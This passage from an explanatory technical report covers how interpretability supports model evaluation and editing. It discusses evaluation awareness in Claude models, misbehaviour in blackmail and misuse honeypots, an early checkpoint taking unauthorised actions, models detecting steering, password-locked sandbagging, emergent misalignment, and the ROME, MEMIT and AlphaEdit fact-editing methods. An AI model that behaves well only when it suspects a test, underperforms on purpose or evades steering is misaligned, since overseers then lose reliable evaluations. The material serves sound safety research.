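Comparing against random directions controls for the size of the intervention, but it doesn't establish that the suppressed direction represents only evaluation awareness. The "fake or suspicious content" feature also makes words like "fraud" more likely. Suppressing it could make the model less wary of dishonest requests in general, and so more willing to help with misuse whether or not it represented the scenario as a test. Anthropic considered a similar possibility, that its directions mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour. It thinks this is unlikely, because neither the prompts nor the features refer to good or bad conduct, but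 can't rule it out.

Anthropic raised a related problem when it repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. The model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If so, it would do the same with real users, and the suppressed run would overstate the risk in production. A useful extra control would be to suppress a direction for suspicion unrelated to tests. If misuse rose just as much, the effect would have little to do with evaluation awareness.

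Anthropic also sampled ten responses from the earlier Sonnet 4.5 checkpoint to each of the 100 honeypots, without intervening on the model. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, four of the features related to fake or artificial content predicted misalignment better than chance, but only weakly. The predictions were weaker still with activations from the prompt alone. So evaluation awareness probably restrains the model a little in ordinary runs, but it explains only a small part of the variation in misalignment.

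Suppression may instead leave much of the awareness in place. In the blackmail test, Anthropic used an activation oracle to read 50 tokens from each Opus 4.6 response. Steering almost eliminated stated awareness. It also substantially lowered the rate of unstated awareness, but that rate was still fairly high. The scoring rule may exaggerate the remaining awareness, because one suggestive reading was enough to count the whole response as aware. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test on 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag 64% of responses that contained no awareness (1 − 0.98⁵⁰).

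A model might also represent the steering itself. *Steering Awareness* (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report when they were being steered and with which concept. The models detected up to 95.5% of cases with concepts they hadn't trained on, and raised no false alarms when there was no steering. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model won't notice steering, although the result doesn't show that models without this training do. The training also didn't make the models resist steering, and on a set of factual questions they became easier to steer.

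A suppressed run can help identify which tests need work, but these doubts make it a poor estimate of how often a model will misbehave in production. If misbehaviour on one suite rises well above the controls, the developer should build a more realistic version of that suite and check whether the behaviour appears without steering.

### What later models showed

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic changed the controls, building them from pairs of neutral sentences, such as one about a train arriving at a station and one about a train leaving it. These controls match the test directions more closely than random SAE features do, because the researchers derive them the same way as the test directions.

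Only one direction, the contrast between testing and conversation, had a sizeable effect in the automated audits. Steering with it moderately raised the rate of misaligned behaviour, to above unsteered Opus 4.5's but below unsteered Sonnet 4.5's. The biggest increases were in cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model. Scores for blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for crimes stayed near zero, even where stated awareness fell a lot.

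Anthropic found much the same with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing three directions led to moderately more misaligned behaviour, again mostly cooperation with misuse, but the model still did better than unsteered Opus 4.6. Average deception scores rose slightly, though no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. Across all three models, suppression mainly affects how readily the model goes along with harmful requests, so misuse tests are a sensible place to start when improving realism.

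Awareness of being tested doesn't always improve behaviour, though. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes transcripts in which an early checkpoint took an unauthorised action even though NLA readings suggested that it represented the environment as fake. In other transcripts, the model represented the situation as an evaluation without saying so, and behaved well. Suppressing awareness could therefore change behaviour in individual scenarios without changing the average, so developers should compare results scenario by scenario.

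### Choosing realistic cases

Readings of internal states can also show which tests a model is likely to recognise. In the Mythos Preview audits, NLA explanations and the model's own text together showed clear evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, usually unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Anthropic found unstated awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns (roughly 0.3%) from its staff's real coding sessions.

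Awareness was especially common in scenarios that threatened the model with shutdown, gave it wide autonomy when the stakes were high, or had it discover something unethical during a routine task. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores on these scenarios. The scenarios are still good candidates for rebuilding because they cover some of the behavior developers most need to measure.

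Anthropic used two measures to test which kinds of scenario Claude Sonnet 5 could tell from real use. The first was the average score of three evaluation-awareness probes, applied to 300 tokens from each transcript. The second was the model's answer to a follow-up question about how likely the transcript was to be a synthetic test. For each measure, Anthropic calculated the AUROC for separating test transcripts from real ones, where 50% is chance.

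The probes and the follow-up question both identified fully invented scenarios, in which another model simulated every user message and tool result. When tests were derived from real coding sessions, the probes could not distinguish them from the originals, although the follow-up question did better. The follow-up question could not distinguish invented scenarios from real sessions when the scenarios ran in a real coding environment with working tools. Anthropic concludes that deriving scenarios from real transcripts makes them more realistic. But some of the most dangerous situations have never occurred, so there may be no real transcript to start from.

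These measures also have weaknesses. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness. It also argues that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The concern about shared assumptions applies to the follow-up question too, since a model that misses something artificial while working may also miss it when asked. Probes don't depend on a model's judgement in the same way, but they can respond to the wrong concept. An awareness probe for Mythos Preview was noisy and correlated only weakly with the NLA's results.

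### Comparing checkpoints by their features

Developers save checkpoints, or snapshots, of a model during training. They can run the same tests on each checkpoint and compare the scores, but this detects only changes that the tests measure. Comparing the checkpoints' SAE features can reveal changes that nobody was looking for.

To compare Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier checkpoint, Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of one checkpoint and verified that it reconstructed activations from the others about as well. It then ran both versions on the same text and calculated, for each feature i:

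Δᵢ = average activation in the later checkpoint − average activation in the earlier one

The researchers ranked the features by this difference and inspected the ones that had changed most. On the honeypots, the "fake or suspicious content" feature rose more than any other. It also ranked first on the research sabotage suite and in the top five on the blackmail and financial crimes suites. On the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the feature couldn't have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

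The choice of text strongly affects which changes a comparison of checkpoints reveals. The features that rose most on ordinary chat questions represented formatting, such as the colon after "Human". Little changed on documents like those used in pretraining. A developer who compared checkpoints only on general text would probably have missed the change in how the model represented alignment tests.

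Anthropic found nothing it considered particularly concerning in the comparison for Opus 4.6. Features for AI in science fiction became less active on misalignment tests, and features for uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on honesty tests. A feature for spiritual and metaphysical content also became more active across many evaluations, which shows that a comparison can produce findings with no clear implication for safety.

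There is a simpler method that needs no SAE. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between two models' scores for the next token:

amplified = new + α × (new − old)

If the new model gives the word "test" a logit of 3, the old model gives it 1, and α is 1, the amplified logit is 3 + (3 − 1) = 5. Sampling from the amplified logits makes new tendencies more frequent, so evaluators need fewer runs to see a rare behaviour. Amplification increased Sonnet 4.5's stated evaluation awareness and often made it appear earlier in the response. It also made the model blunter, probably because training had reduced its tendency to flatter users. The method can reveal only changes that affect the output logits, but those effects are much easier to interpret than a list of features.

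### Persona features and early warning

Feature comparison is especially useful when training on one subject changes behaviour on others. Researchers have found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they call emergent misalignment. A developer who tested the fine-tuned model only on code would miss those answers.

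*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper by OpenAI researchers, traced the effect to particular features in GPT-4o. Feature 10, which the researchers named the "toxic persona" feature, was the most effective at steering the original model towards misalignment. In pretraining documents, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, it responded most to those that ask the assistant to play a different character.

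If narrow training can activate a general character, tests after fine-tuning should cover subjects far from the training data. They should also include jailbreaks that assign the assistant a new persona, since these activate the same feature.

A feature can shift a lot during fine-tuning without causing misalignment. If a developer fine-tunes a model on bad medical advice, features for medicine will rise along with any feature for a toxic persona. Suppose a medical feature rises from 0.2 to 0.9 and the persona feature from 0.1 to 0.5. In a second model trained on good medical advice, the medical feature also reaches 0.9 but the persona feature stays at 0.1. Subtracting the second model's values from the first's leaves 0 for medicine and 0.4 for the persona.

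*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses a comparison that cancels out shifts due only to the subject of the training. For each subject, it takes the 200 features that rose most as possible causes of misalignment, and the 200 that fell most as possible means of reversing it. The researchers then select from these by hand, favouring features that shift in several subjects and those with labels about jailbreaks, deception, a mocking tone or similar. Selecting by label is practical, but it can miss a cause with a harmless-looking label, so steering is still needed to show which features affect behaviour.

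To give early warning, a feature would have to rise at a checkpoint where behavioural tests still looked normal, precede misbehaviour if training continued, and stay low in most healthy training runs. Neither the text that activates the toxic persona feature nor the effect of steering with it shows that the feature would rise before misbehaviour appeared. In Sonnet 4.5, stated awareness and the internal features both increased over training, so that case doesn't establish early warning either. Still, once researchers have identified a feature like this, tracking it at every checkpoint takes little extra work, and a rise is a good reason to run broader tests before continuing training.

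### Deriving test cases from a mechanism

Factual benchmarks usually report how often a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or declines to answer, but these totals can hide different problems. On one closed-book benchmark, Claude Sonnet 5 had a net score (correct minus incorrect answers) of 0.20 and Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.21, but Sonnet 5 answered 26.5% of the questions incorrectly and Opus 4.6 answered 30.3% incorrectly. To write better questions, a developer needs to know why a model answers when it should decline.

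*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) identifies part of the reason. It used SAEs to find directions that indicate whether a model recognises a person, film or other entity as one it can recall facts about. Steering along these directions could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent facts about unknown ones when it would otherwise have declined. The unknown-entity signal seems to work by disrupting the attention heads that normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

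If recognition affects whether the model answers, the risky cases are those where the model's recognition of an entity does not match what it knows. A question might activate the recognition direction even though the model doesn't know the answer, for example if it asks about an obscure person with a famous surname or a minor detail of a famous person's life. A developer could write questions of both kinds, measure how strongly each activates the recognition direction, and check whether this predicts invented answers. Questions about entities that the model knows well but seems not to recognise would test for needless refusals. A random sample of questions could contain few of these cases.

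The SAEs were trained on the base model, yet the directions also affected refusals in the chat model. The researchers suggest that chat training reused an existing mechanism. A developer may therefore be able to apply a test derived from one version to the next, after checking that the direction still has the same effect.

Internal mechanisms can also help predict how a model will do on unfamiliar inputs. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) base these predictions on variables that play a causal role in the model's computation. For example, a model that answers "What is the capital of the country that contains Lyon?" in two steps must first represent France. One of their methods, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed such a variable. The other, value probing, reads the variable's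 value and uses it to predict whether the answer will be correct.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and instruction following. The methods predicted correctness well on familiar kinds of input, and on unfamiliar ones they did better than methods that ignored causal roles. This makes sense because a feature that only correlates with correct answers in one dataset may not do so in another. A developer could use such predictions to find new inputs where the model is likely to fail, then focus human checking on those. But the developer would first need to identify the causal variables, which is feasible for a task with clear steps but much harder for something as open-ended as whether a model will deceive a user.

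### Deliberate underperformance

Low scores can also mislead, because a model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than it could. This matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score might lead a developer to release a model with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic looked for sandbagging in Opus 4.6 by suppressing directions for evaluation awareness and refusal while it answered two sets of practical biology questions. Accuracy didn't change significantly. That is mildly reassuring, but the model could still be sandbagging through a mechanism that those directions don't affect.

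*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) is a harder test of detection methods because some of the models really were underperforming. A red team trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. Each of these models had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, to show that it still had the ability. The red team also built benign models designed to provoke false accusations. A blue team then had to work out which models were sandbagging.

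Simple methods based on the models' internals did not reliably separate deliberate underperformance from lack of ability. The red team had trained the models directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about a test or plan to deceive anyone, and a probe for either would have had little to detect. Future models might sandbag in ways that leave clearer internal signs, but for now, finding no signs of sandbagging is only weak evidence that a low score reflects a model's real ability.

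Comparing versions of a model sometimes shows more directly whether a lower score means a lost ability. Anthropic searched about 200 evaluations for cases where a later Opus 4.6 checkpoint did clearly worse than an earlier one, and found eight. In three, which concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the later checkpoints were refusing to answer. A version trained without safeguards didn't refuse and scored highly, so the ability was still there. In two others, refusals were rare and Anthropic had no clear explanation for the drop, though a brief investigation suggested harmless variation.

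## Editing stored facts in located weights

When a test shows that a model has a fact wrong, the developer may want to correct it without retraining. The best-known editing methods do this by changing one weight matrix in one or a few MLP layers. They rely on a theory of how MLPs store facts and on experiments that locate the layers where a model recalls them.

### MLPs as stores of keys and values

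An MLP, also called a feed-forward layer, multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a non-linear function f, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Leaving out constant terms:

MLP(x) = f(x·W_in)·W_out

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed reading the MLP as a lookup. Each column of W_in is a key, and its dot product with x measures how well the input matches some pattern. The corresponding row of W_out is that key's value. The MLP adds up the values, weighting each by how strongly its key matched. If the first key matches with strength 2, the second with strength 0.5 and the others not at all, the output is 2 × (first value) + 0.5 × (second value).

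To see what the keys match, the researchers sampled 160 of them from a 16-layer model and gave graduate students the 25 text fragments that most activated each key. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to phrases about being part of something, another to text about television shows.

However, a single key doesn't hold a whole fact. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 keys, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual value. The editing methods below therefore treat all the match strengths together as one long key, k = f(x·W_in). If we write vectors as columns and call the second matrix W, the MLP's output is

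v = W k

On this view, a model stores a fact when W maps the key for a subject to a value that encodes the fact. Many newer models use a gated MLP, which Zhang and colleagues note has an additional matrix, but its last step still multiplies a key by a weight matrix.

### Tracing a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used causal tracing to look for the layers that recall a fact. Causal tracing is activation patching in which the corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, such as "The Space Needle", instead of swapping in another subject. The researchers restored clean activations and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned, averaging over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single activation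 at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 percentage points on average. Restoring the output of one MLP did almost nothing, but restoring ten neighbouring MLPs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. When the researchers froze the MLPs in their noisy state, restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer helped.

These results suggested that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model finishes processing its name, and that attention later moves those facts to the end of the prompt. Zhang and Nanda found that noise exaggerates the size of the peak.

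### The ROME update

Meng and colleagues tested the theory by trying to rewrite a fact. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), changes W in one layer so that the subject's key produces a new value, while disturbing the other stored values as little as possible. It has three ingredients:

- k* is the key for the subject. ROME reads it at the last token of the subject's name and averages it over about 50 texts with different random words before the name.
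- v* is the value that should come out. ROME finds it by gradient descent, searching for an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages changes to how the model completes "[subject] is a". No weights change during this search.
- C = KKᵀ summarises the keys already in use, which are the columns of K. The researchers estimated it from Wikipedia text.

The edited matrix W' is then

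W' = W + (v* − W k*)(C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*)

To derive this, assume that training left W as the best least-squares fit from the existing keys K to their values V. In other words, W minimises ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

W C = V Kᵀ

W' should minimise the same error, but with the extra condition that W'k* = v* exactly. Adding the condition with a Lagrange multiplier Λ, which is a column vector, gives

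W' C = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ

Subtract the previous equation and multiply on the right by C⁻¹. Because C is symmetric, the result is

W' = W + Λ (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ

The condition W'k* = v* now fixes Λ. Multiplying both sides by k* gives v* = Wk* + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*, and since (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* is a single number, dividing by it gives

Λ = (v* − W k*) / ((C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k*)

Substituting this into the equation for W' gives the ROME formula. To check it, multiply W' by k*. The number (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* appears above and below the line and cancels:

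W'k* = Wk* + (v* − Wk*) = v*

A small example shows what else changes. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that every key initially produces itself, and let k* = (1, 0) and v* = (1, 1). The missing part is v* − Wk* = (0, 1), and the divisor is 1. The new matrix W' has the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which gives these outputs:

| Key | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
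| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.4) |

The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key, so its output stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key and picks up 0.6 of the change, although nobody asked for that. In general, a key k receives this share of the edit:

(k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k) / (k*ᵀ C⁻¹ k*)

The matrix C⁻¹ steers the edit away from directions that existing keys use heavily, which reduces spillover but can't eliminate it. If two landmarks have similar keys, changing the stored location of one to Paris may also change the other's.

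The researchers measured this with CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". False statements are a stricter test than true ones because the model is unlikely to favour them before the edit. They used three main scores. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generality is the same measure on reworded prompts. Specificity is how often the model still prefers the correct answer for related, unedited subjects.

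On GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, single ROME edits scored 99.9% for efficacy and 99.1% for generality. Specificity was 78.9%, down from 83.0% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 100% efficacy but only 10.3% specificity. These scores may miss some effects of editing. Fifteen volunteers who compared texts from edited GPT-2 XL models tended to find ROME's output more consistent with the new fact but less fluent than the output of a constrained form of fine-tuning.

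### Many edits at once

When researchers applied ROME repeatedly to GPT-J, its performance began to degrade at 32 edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed MEMIT to insert thousands of facts together. For one layer, the change to W is

Δ = R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the keys for all the new facts. R is the difference between the values the layer should produce for these keys and the values it produces now. C₀ is the summary of existing keys, multiplied by a constant that sets how much weight old knowledge gets.

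According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two methods is that ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimises squared error over the new and old facts together. In the example above, with C₀ as the identity, MEMIT would make only half the change. The output for (1, 0) would be (1, 0.5) and the output for (0.6, 0.8) would be (0.6, 1.1), so the spillover would be smaller but the edit would be incomplete.

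MEMIT spreads its edits over several layers. In GPT-J, tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. The method first finds the activation at layer 8 that would produce the new answer and calculates the gap between it and the current activation. It then edits the weights in layer 3, aiming to close one sixth of that gap. After recomputing the activations, it edits layer 4 to close one fifth of what remains, and it continues this way up to layer 8, where it aims to close the rest.

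AlphaEdit adds stronger protection for existing knowledge. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, took keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, stacked them in a matrix K₀, and looked for directions that these keys hardly use. These are the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.01. With these eigenvectors as the columns of U, the matrix P = UUᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along them. Replacing the change Δ with ΔP gives

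(W + ΔP)K₀ ≈ WK₀

because PK₀ is almost zero. The outputs for the sampled keys therefore stay nearly the same. AlphaEdit also penalises large changes and changes that disturb earlier edits.

Suppose that (0.6, 0.8) in the toy example is a key to protect. The only direction at right angles to it is (0.8, −0.6). If the penalties are ignored, an edit confined to that direction can still turn (1, 0) into (1, 1) without changing the output for (0.6, 0.8). But the output for (0, 1), which the ROME edit left unchanged, falls from (0, 1) to (0, 0.25). The projection protects the keys on its list but can cause damage to others. Adding (0, 1) to the list would leave no free direction, so no edit would be possible. Real models have thousands of dimensions, but their free space is also finite.

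The original papers' results on CounterFact, all from before 2025, look like this:

| Method and model | Edits | Efficacy | Generality | Specificity (before editing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 1 at a time, reset after each | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% (83.0%) |
| ROME, GPT-J | 10,000, one after another | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% (83.5%) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 together | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% (83.5%) |
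| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 in successive batches | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% (89.5%) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2,000 in successive batches | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% (89.5%) |

A score near 50% is no better than guessing between the old answer and the new one. MEMIT handles one large batch much better than a long series of updates, which is a problem for anyone who needs to make corrections every week. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that related facts deteriorated steadily as MEMIT edits to GPT-J accumulated one at a time. AlphaEdit did far better with successive batches, but its specificity on Llama 3 still fell by more than 20 points. Its guarantee covers the sampled keys, and evidently didn't protect all the related facts in the test.

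### Whether tracing finds the right layer

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for individual facts. If tracing shows where to edit, editing a fact should work best in the layers where that fact has its strongest tracing effect.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J had right, then edited each one with ROME at various layers. Many facts traced to layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet editing inside that range still worked. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

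One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But the researchers also tested fine-tuning and MEMIT, and tried tasks with more room for differences, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing still explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation than the choice of layer did. It helped most on an artificial task that used the same noisy input as tracing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the trace.

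The original ROME experiments partly support the use of tracing. Averaged over many facts, edits worked best in the middle layers and at the last token of the subject's name, where the average tracing effect was also strong. Hase and colleagues accept that tracing helped identify the role of that token, but object to using it to choose a layer. Average results can suggest a good default layer without helping to choose one for a particular fact.

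They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to do so. Since each layer adds to the residual stream, a large enough addition at layer 6 may override the contribution of the layers that originally stored the fact. Tracing then shows where information is, while editing shows where an intervention works, an example of the wider gap between explaining a model and controlling it. The experiments used short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so larger models might behave differently. The practical advice for developers is to test edits at several layers on a validation set and choose by the results.

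### What newer tests found

The early scores compare the probabilities of two fixed answers, but users see text that the model generates. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a test from 19,249 ordinary questions and used editing methods to correct those each model got wrong. The edited Llama 2 7B answered correctly 38.5% of the time, averaged over six methods, compared with about 96% on conventional tests.

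Much of the difference comes from teacher forcing. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains that the tester feeds in the question with the correct answer attached, and the model predicts all the answer's tokens in one pass. Suppose the answer has four tokens and the edited model gets the first one wrong. The test supplies the correct first token anyway, so the model may predict the other three correctly and score 75%, even though a user would have seen an answer that was wrong from the first word. Older tests also cut off the output at the length of the correct answer, which hides any false or repetitive text that follows.

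The 38.5% average understates the performance of the methods described here, because it includes two that add new modules to the model, which scored only 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%. On Llama 3 8B, they scored 69.1% and 64.9%. Rewording the question reduced ROME's scores to 41.1% and 57.0% on the two models. These figures are for single edits, each made to a fresh copy of the model. After 1,000 successive edits, average success across methods was about 10%.

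AlphaEdit was designed for this situation but had been tested only up to 3,000 edits. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reproduced its efficacy, generality and specificity at 2,000 edits and then continued to 10,000. By 5,000 edits, efficacy had dropped to between 48% and 49% on all four models tested. At 10,000 it had risen to 97.8% on GPT-J and 69.4% on Llama 3 8B, while the other two models stayed near 48%. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't say whether GPT-J had recovered or the test was at fault, so 5,000 is not a dependable limit.

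Long editing runs also damaged abilities unrelated to the edited facts. Llama 3 8B's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Its score on a test of when to refuse a request dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits. A developer who checked only the edited facts could release a model with weaker safety behaviour.

The method doesn't transfer to every model. Its efficacy was 99.8% on Qwen2.5 3B after 2,000 edits, but only 48.9% on Phi-3 and 45.3% on Gemma 2. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that Phi-3's combined weight matrices cause the method to target the wrong location. Gemma 2 rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, so the change that reaches the stream may differ from the one calculated.

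In the reproduction, text that edited models generated freely was often incoherent, even when their probability scores matched those in the original paper. The released code had a flaw in how it generated text, and working around it seemed to fix the output of unedited models but not that of edited ones. The researchers don't know whether the cause is another fault in the code or damage from the edits, so anyone using the method should read what the edited model writes before trusting the scores.

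Evidence on implied facts is older and less systematic. Yang and colleagues left them out of their test, and the clearest account is in the 2022 papers' discussion of limitations. A ROME edit works in one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This is because the edit attaches a value to the key for the Space Needle, and a question that mentions only Seattle produces a different key.

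An edited model can also generate claims that fit the new fact but that the edit doesn't support. After the edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated the claim that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. The same could happen with a true correction. If an edit updates the location of a company's headquarters, the model might also generate a false reason for the move or a false name for a new chief executive.

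### Editing compared with other corrections

Suppose a shop's support assistant tells customers they have 30 days to return goods, but the period is now 14. The shop could put the new period in the assistant's system prompt. It can do this in minutes without access to the weights, and undo it by deleting the line. However, every correction takes up space in every conversation, so this becomes unwieldy with thousands of facts.

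Retrieval suits a large or changing collection of facts. The system searches a set of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Staff can correct a document without changing the model, and can check which passages the model received. Retrieval can still fail if the search misses the right passage or the model ignores it.

Fine-tuning and editing both change the weights, so they add nothing to the prompt and need no search, but they require access to the weights and a new round of testing. Editing is not clearly more accurate than fine-tuning. In tests by Yang and colleagues, a fine-tuning method called FT-M corrected 61.1% of errors on Llama 2 7B, compared with 58.5% for ROME, but only 56.0% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 69.1% for ROME. Editing is not necessarily quicker either. In 2022, 10,000 MEMIT edits took 7.4 hours, while fine-tuning took about 29 minutes.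 However, the MEMIT code was not optimised, and the fine-tuned model could no longer write normal text.

An edit is also specific to one model, because the keys, the values and C all come from that model's activations. The developer has to calculate them again for the model's successor, but can usually reuse a corrected document or prompt unchanged.

For most deployed assistants, prompting is the sensible first choice when there are only a few corrections, and retrieval is when there are many. Editing makes more sense for a small number of stable facts in a model that has to work without a document store, such as one running offline on a device. Even then, fine-tuning is worth testing on the same questions. Removing a whole domain of knowledge is a different task with its own methods.

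Little is publicly known about whether anyone corrects facts this way in production. The published tests of ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit described above used open models with at most 20 billion parameters, not services with users. Orgad and colleagues consider targeted changes to a model's components one of the most actionable outcomes of interpretability research because they could allow quick and inexpensive bug fixes, but describe them as "not yet fully practical". Companies may use such edits without announcing it, but the public results don't show how well the edits work on models of the size now in wide use.

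## Changing behaviour through weights and training

To edit a stored fact, developers start from its subject, such as the Space Needle, whose key leads to the value that needs to change. A habit like flattery has no single subject, since it can appear in conversations about poems, tax returns and business plans. To reduce it, developers have to find something those conversations share. They may be able to use a direction in activation space, since one direction can track a trait across many subjects. Developers can use this direction to choose training data, or they can alter the activations during training so that the model learns something different from the same data.

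### Extracting a persona vector

In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. The traits that come up most in later tests are sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), hallucination (inventing facts) and malice, which the researchers call "evil". Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the recipe:

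1. Researchers write questions that tend to bring the trait out, along with some prompts that ask for the trait and others that ask for its opposite.
2. A model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. A second model judges the answers, and the researchers keep only those that came out as intended.
3. They run the model they want to change on both sets of answers and, at each layer, average the activations over all the response tokens.
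4. They subtract one average from the other: v = h̄(trait) − h̄(opposite).

This is the difference in means again, but averaged over whole responses instead of the last token. It takes little compute. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) needed less than one GPU-hour for each model they tested in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*.

### Screening training data

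A developer can use the vector to estimate what a training example would teach. The model reads the example's prompt and response, and the developer averages the activations over the response and takes the dot product with v̂, the unit vector along v. Some prompts raise this score whatever the answer is, so it helps to subtract the score of the model's own answer to the same prompt:

shift = (h̄(training response) − h̄(own response)) · v̂

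If a training response scores 3.1 for sycophancy and the model's own answer scores 0.6, the shift is 2.5, and training on the example would probably make the model more sycophantic. If both score 3.1, training on the example would have little effect on the model's sycophancy. The developer can rank the examples by shift and inspect or remove those with the largest shifts.

According to *Concept Influence* (2026), the original persona vector work showed that the vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will bring out a given persona. *Concept Influence* reports higher accuracy from combining such vectors with influence methods, which use gradients to estimate how each example changes the model.

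A language model could instead read every example and flag the bad ones, which should work well for openly harmful text. The case for reading activations is stronger when the data looks innocent. Kaczér and colleagues cite experiments in which models became broadly misaligned after training on number sequences or unpopular aesthetic preferences, neither of which a reader would think to remove. Those experiments are a reason to try an activation score, though they don't show that it would have caught the problem.

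A persona vector also detects only the trait it was built for. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) start from SAE features instead. They use preference data, which consists of pairs of answers with the better one labelled, and test statistically which features distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones. A person then reads the list and decides which differences the model should learn. With this method, they found that training on Dolci, a common open preference dataset, made a model easier to jailbreak.

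A developer who finds an unwanted trait in the training data can try to counteract it without deleting the examples. Bhalla and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B one of five traits, such as formality or overconfidence, by altering the training data for 5% of prompts. They then compared deleting the tokens that expressed the trait with three methods that keep the data: steering the activations during training, adding a prompt that explains the trait, and lowering the reward for it. Deletion was the least reliable method for diffuse traits, which is unsurprising because a trait like formality isn't confined to particular words.

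### Why adding a trait can prevent it

Preventative steering keeps the training data and adds the persona vector to the activations at every token during fine-tuning:

h̃ = h + εv

The multiplier ε sets the strength. When training ends, the developer stops adding the vector. A simplified case shows why making a model more evil while training it on evil data can work, even though it seems perverse.

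With steering, the activation's component along the trait direction is the sum of the model's own contribution, a, and the steering contribution, ε. Suppose a starts at 0 and the training data fits best when the sum is 2. The error is then (a + ε − 2)², and gradient descent changes a in proportion to −2(a + ε − 2).

| Steering ε | Error at the start | Initial push on a | a after training |
|---|---|---|---|
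| 0 | 4 | +4 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

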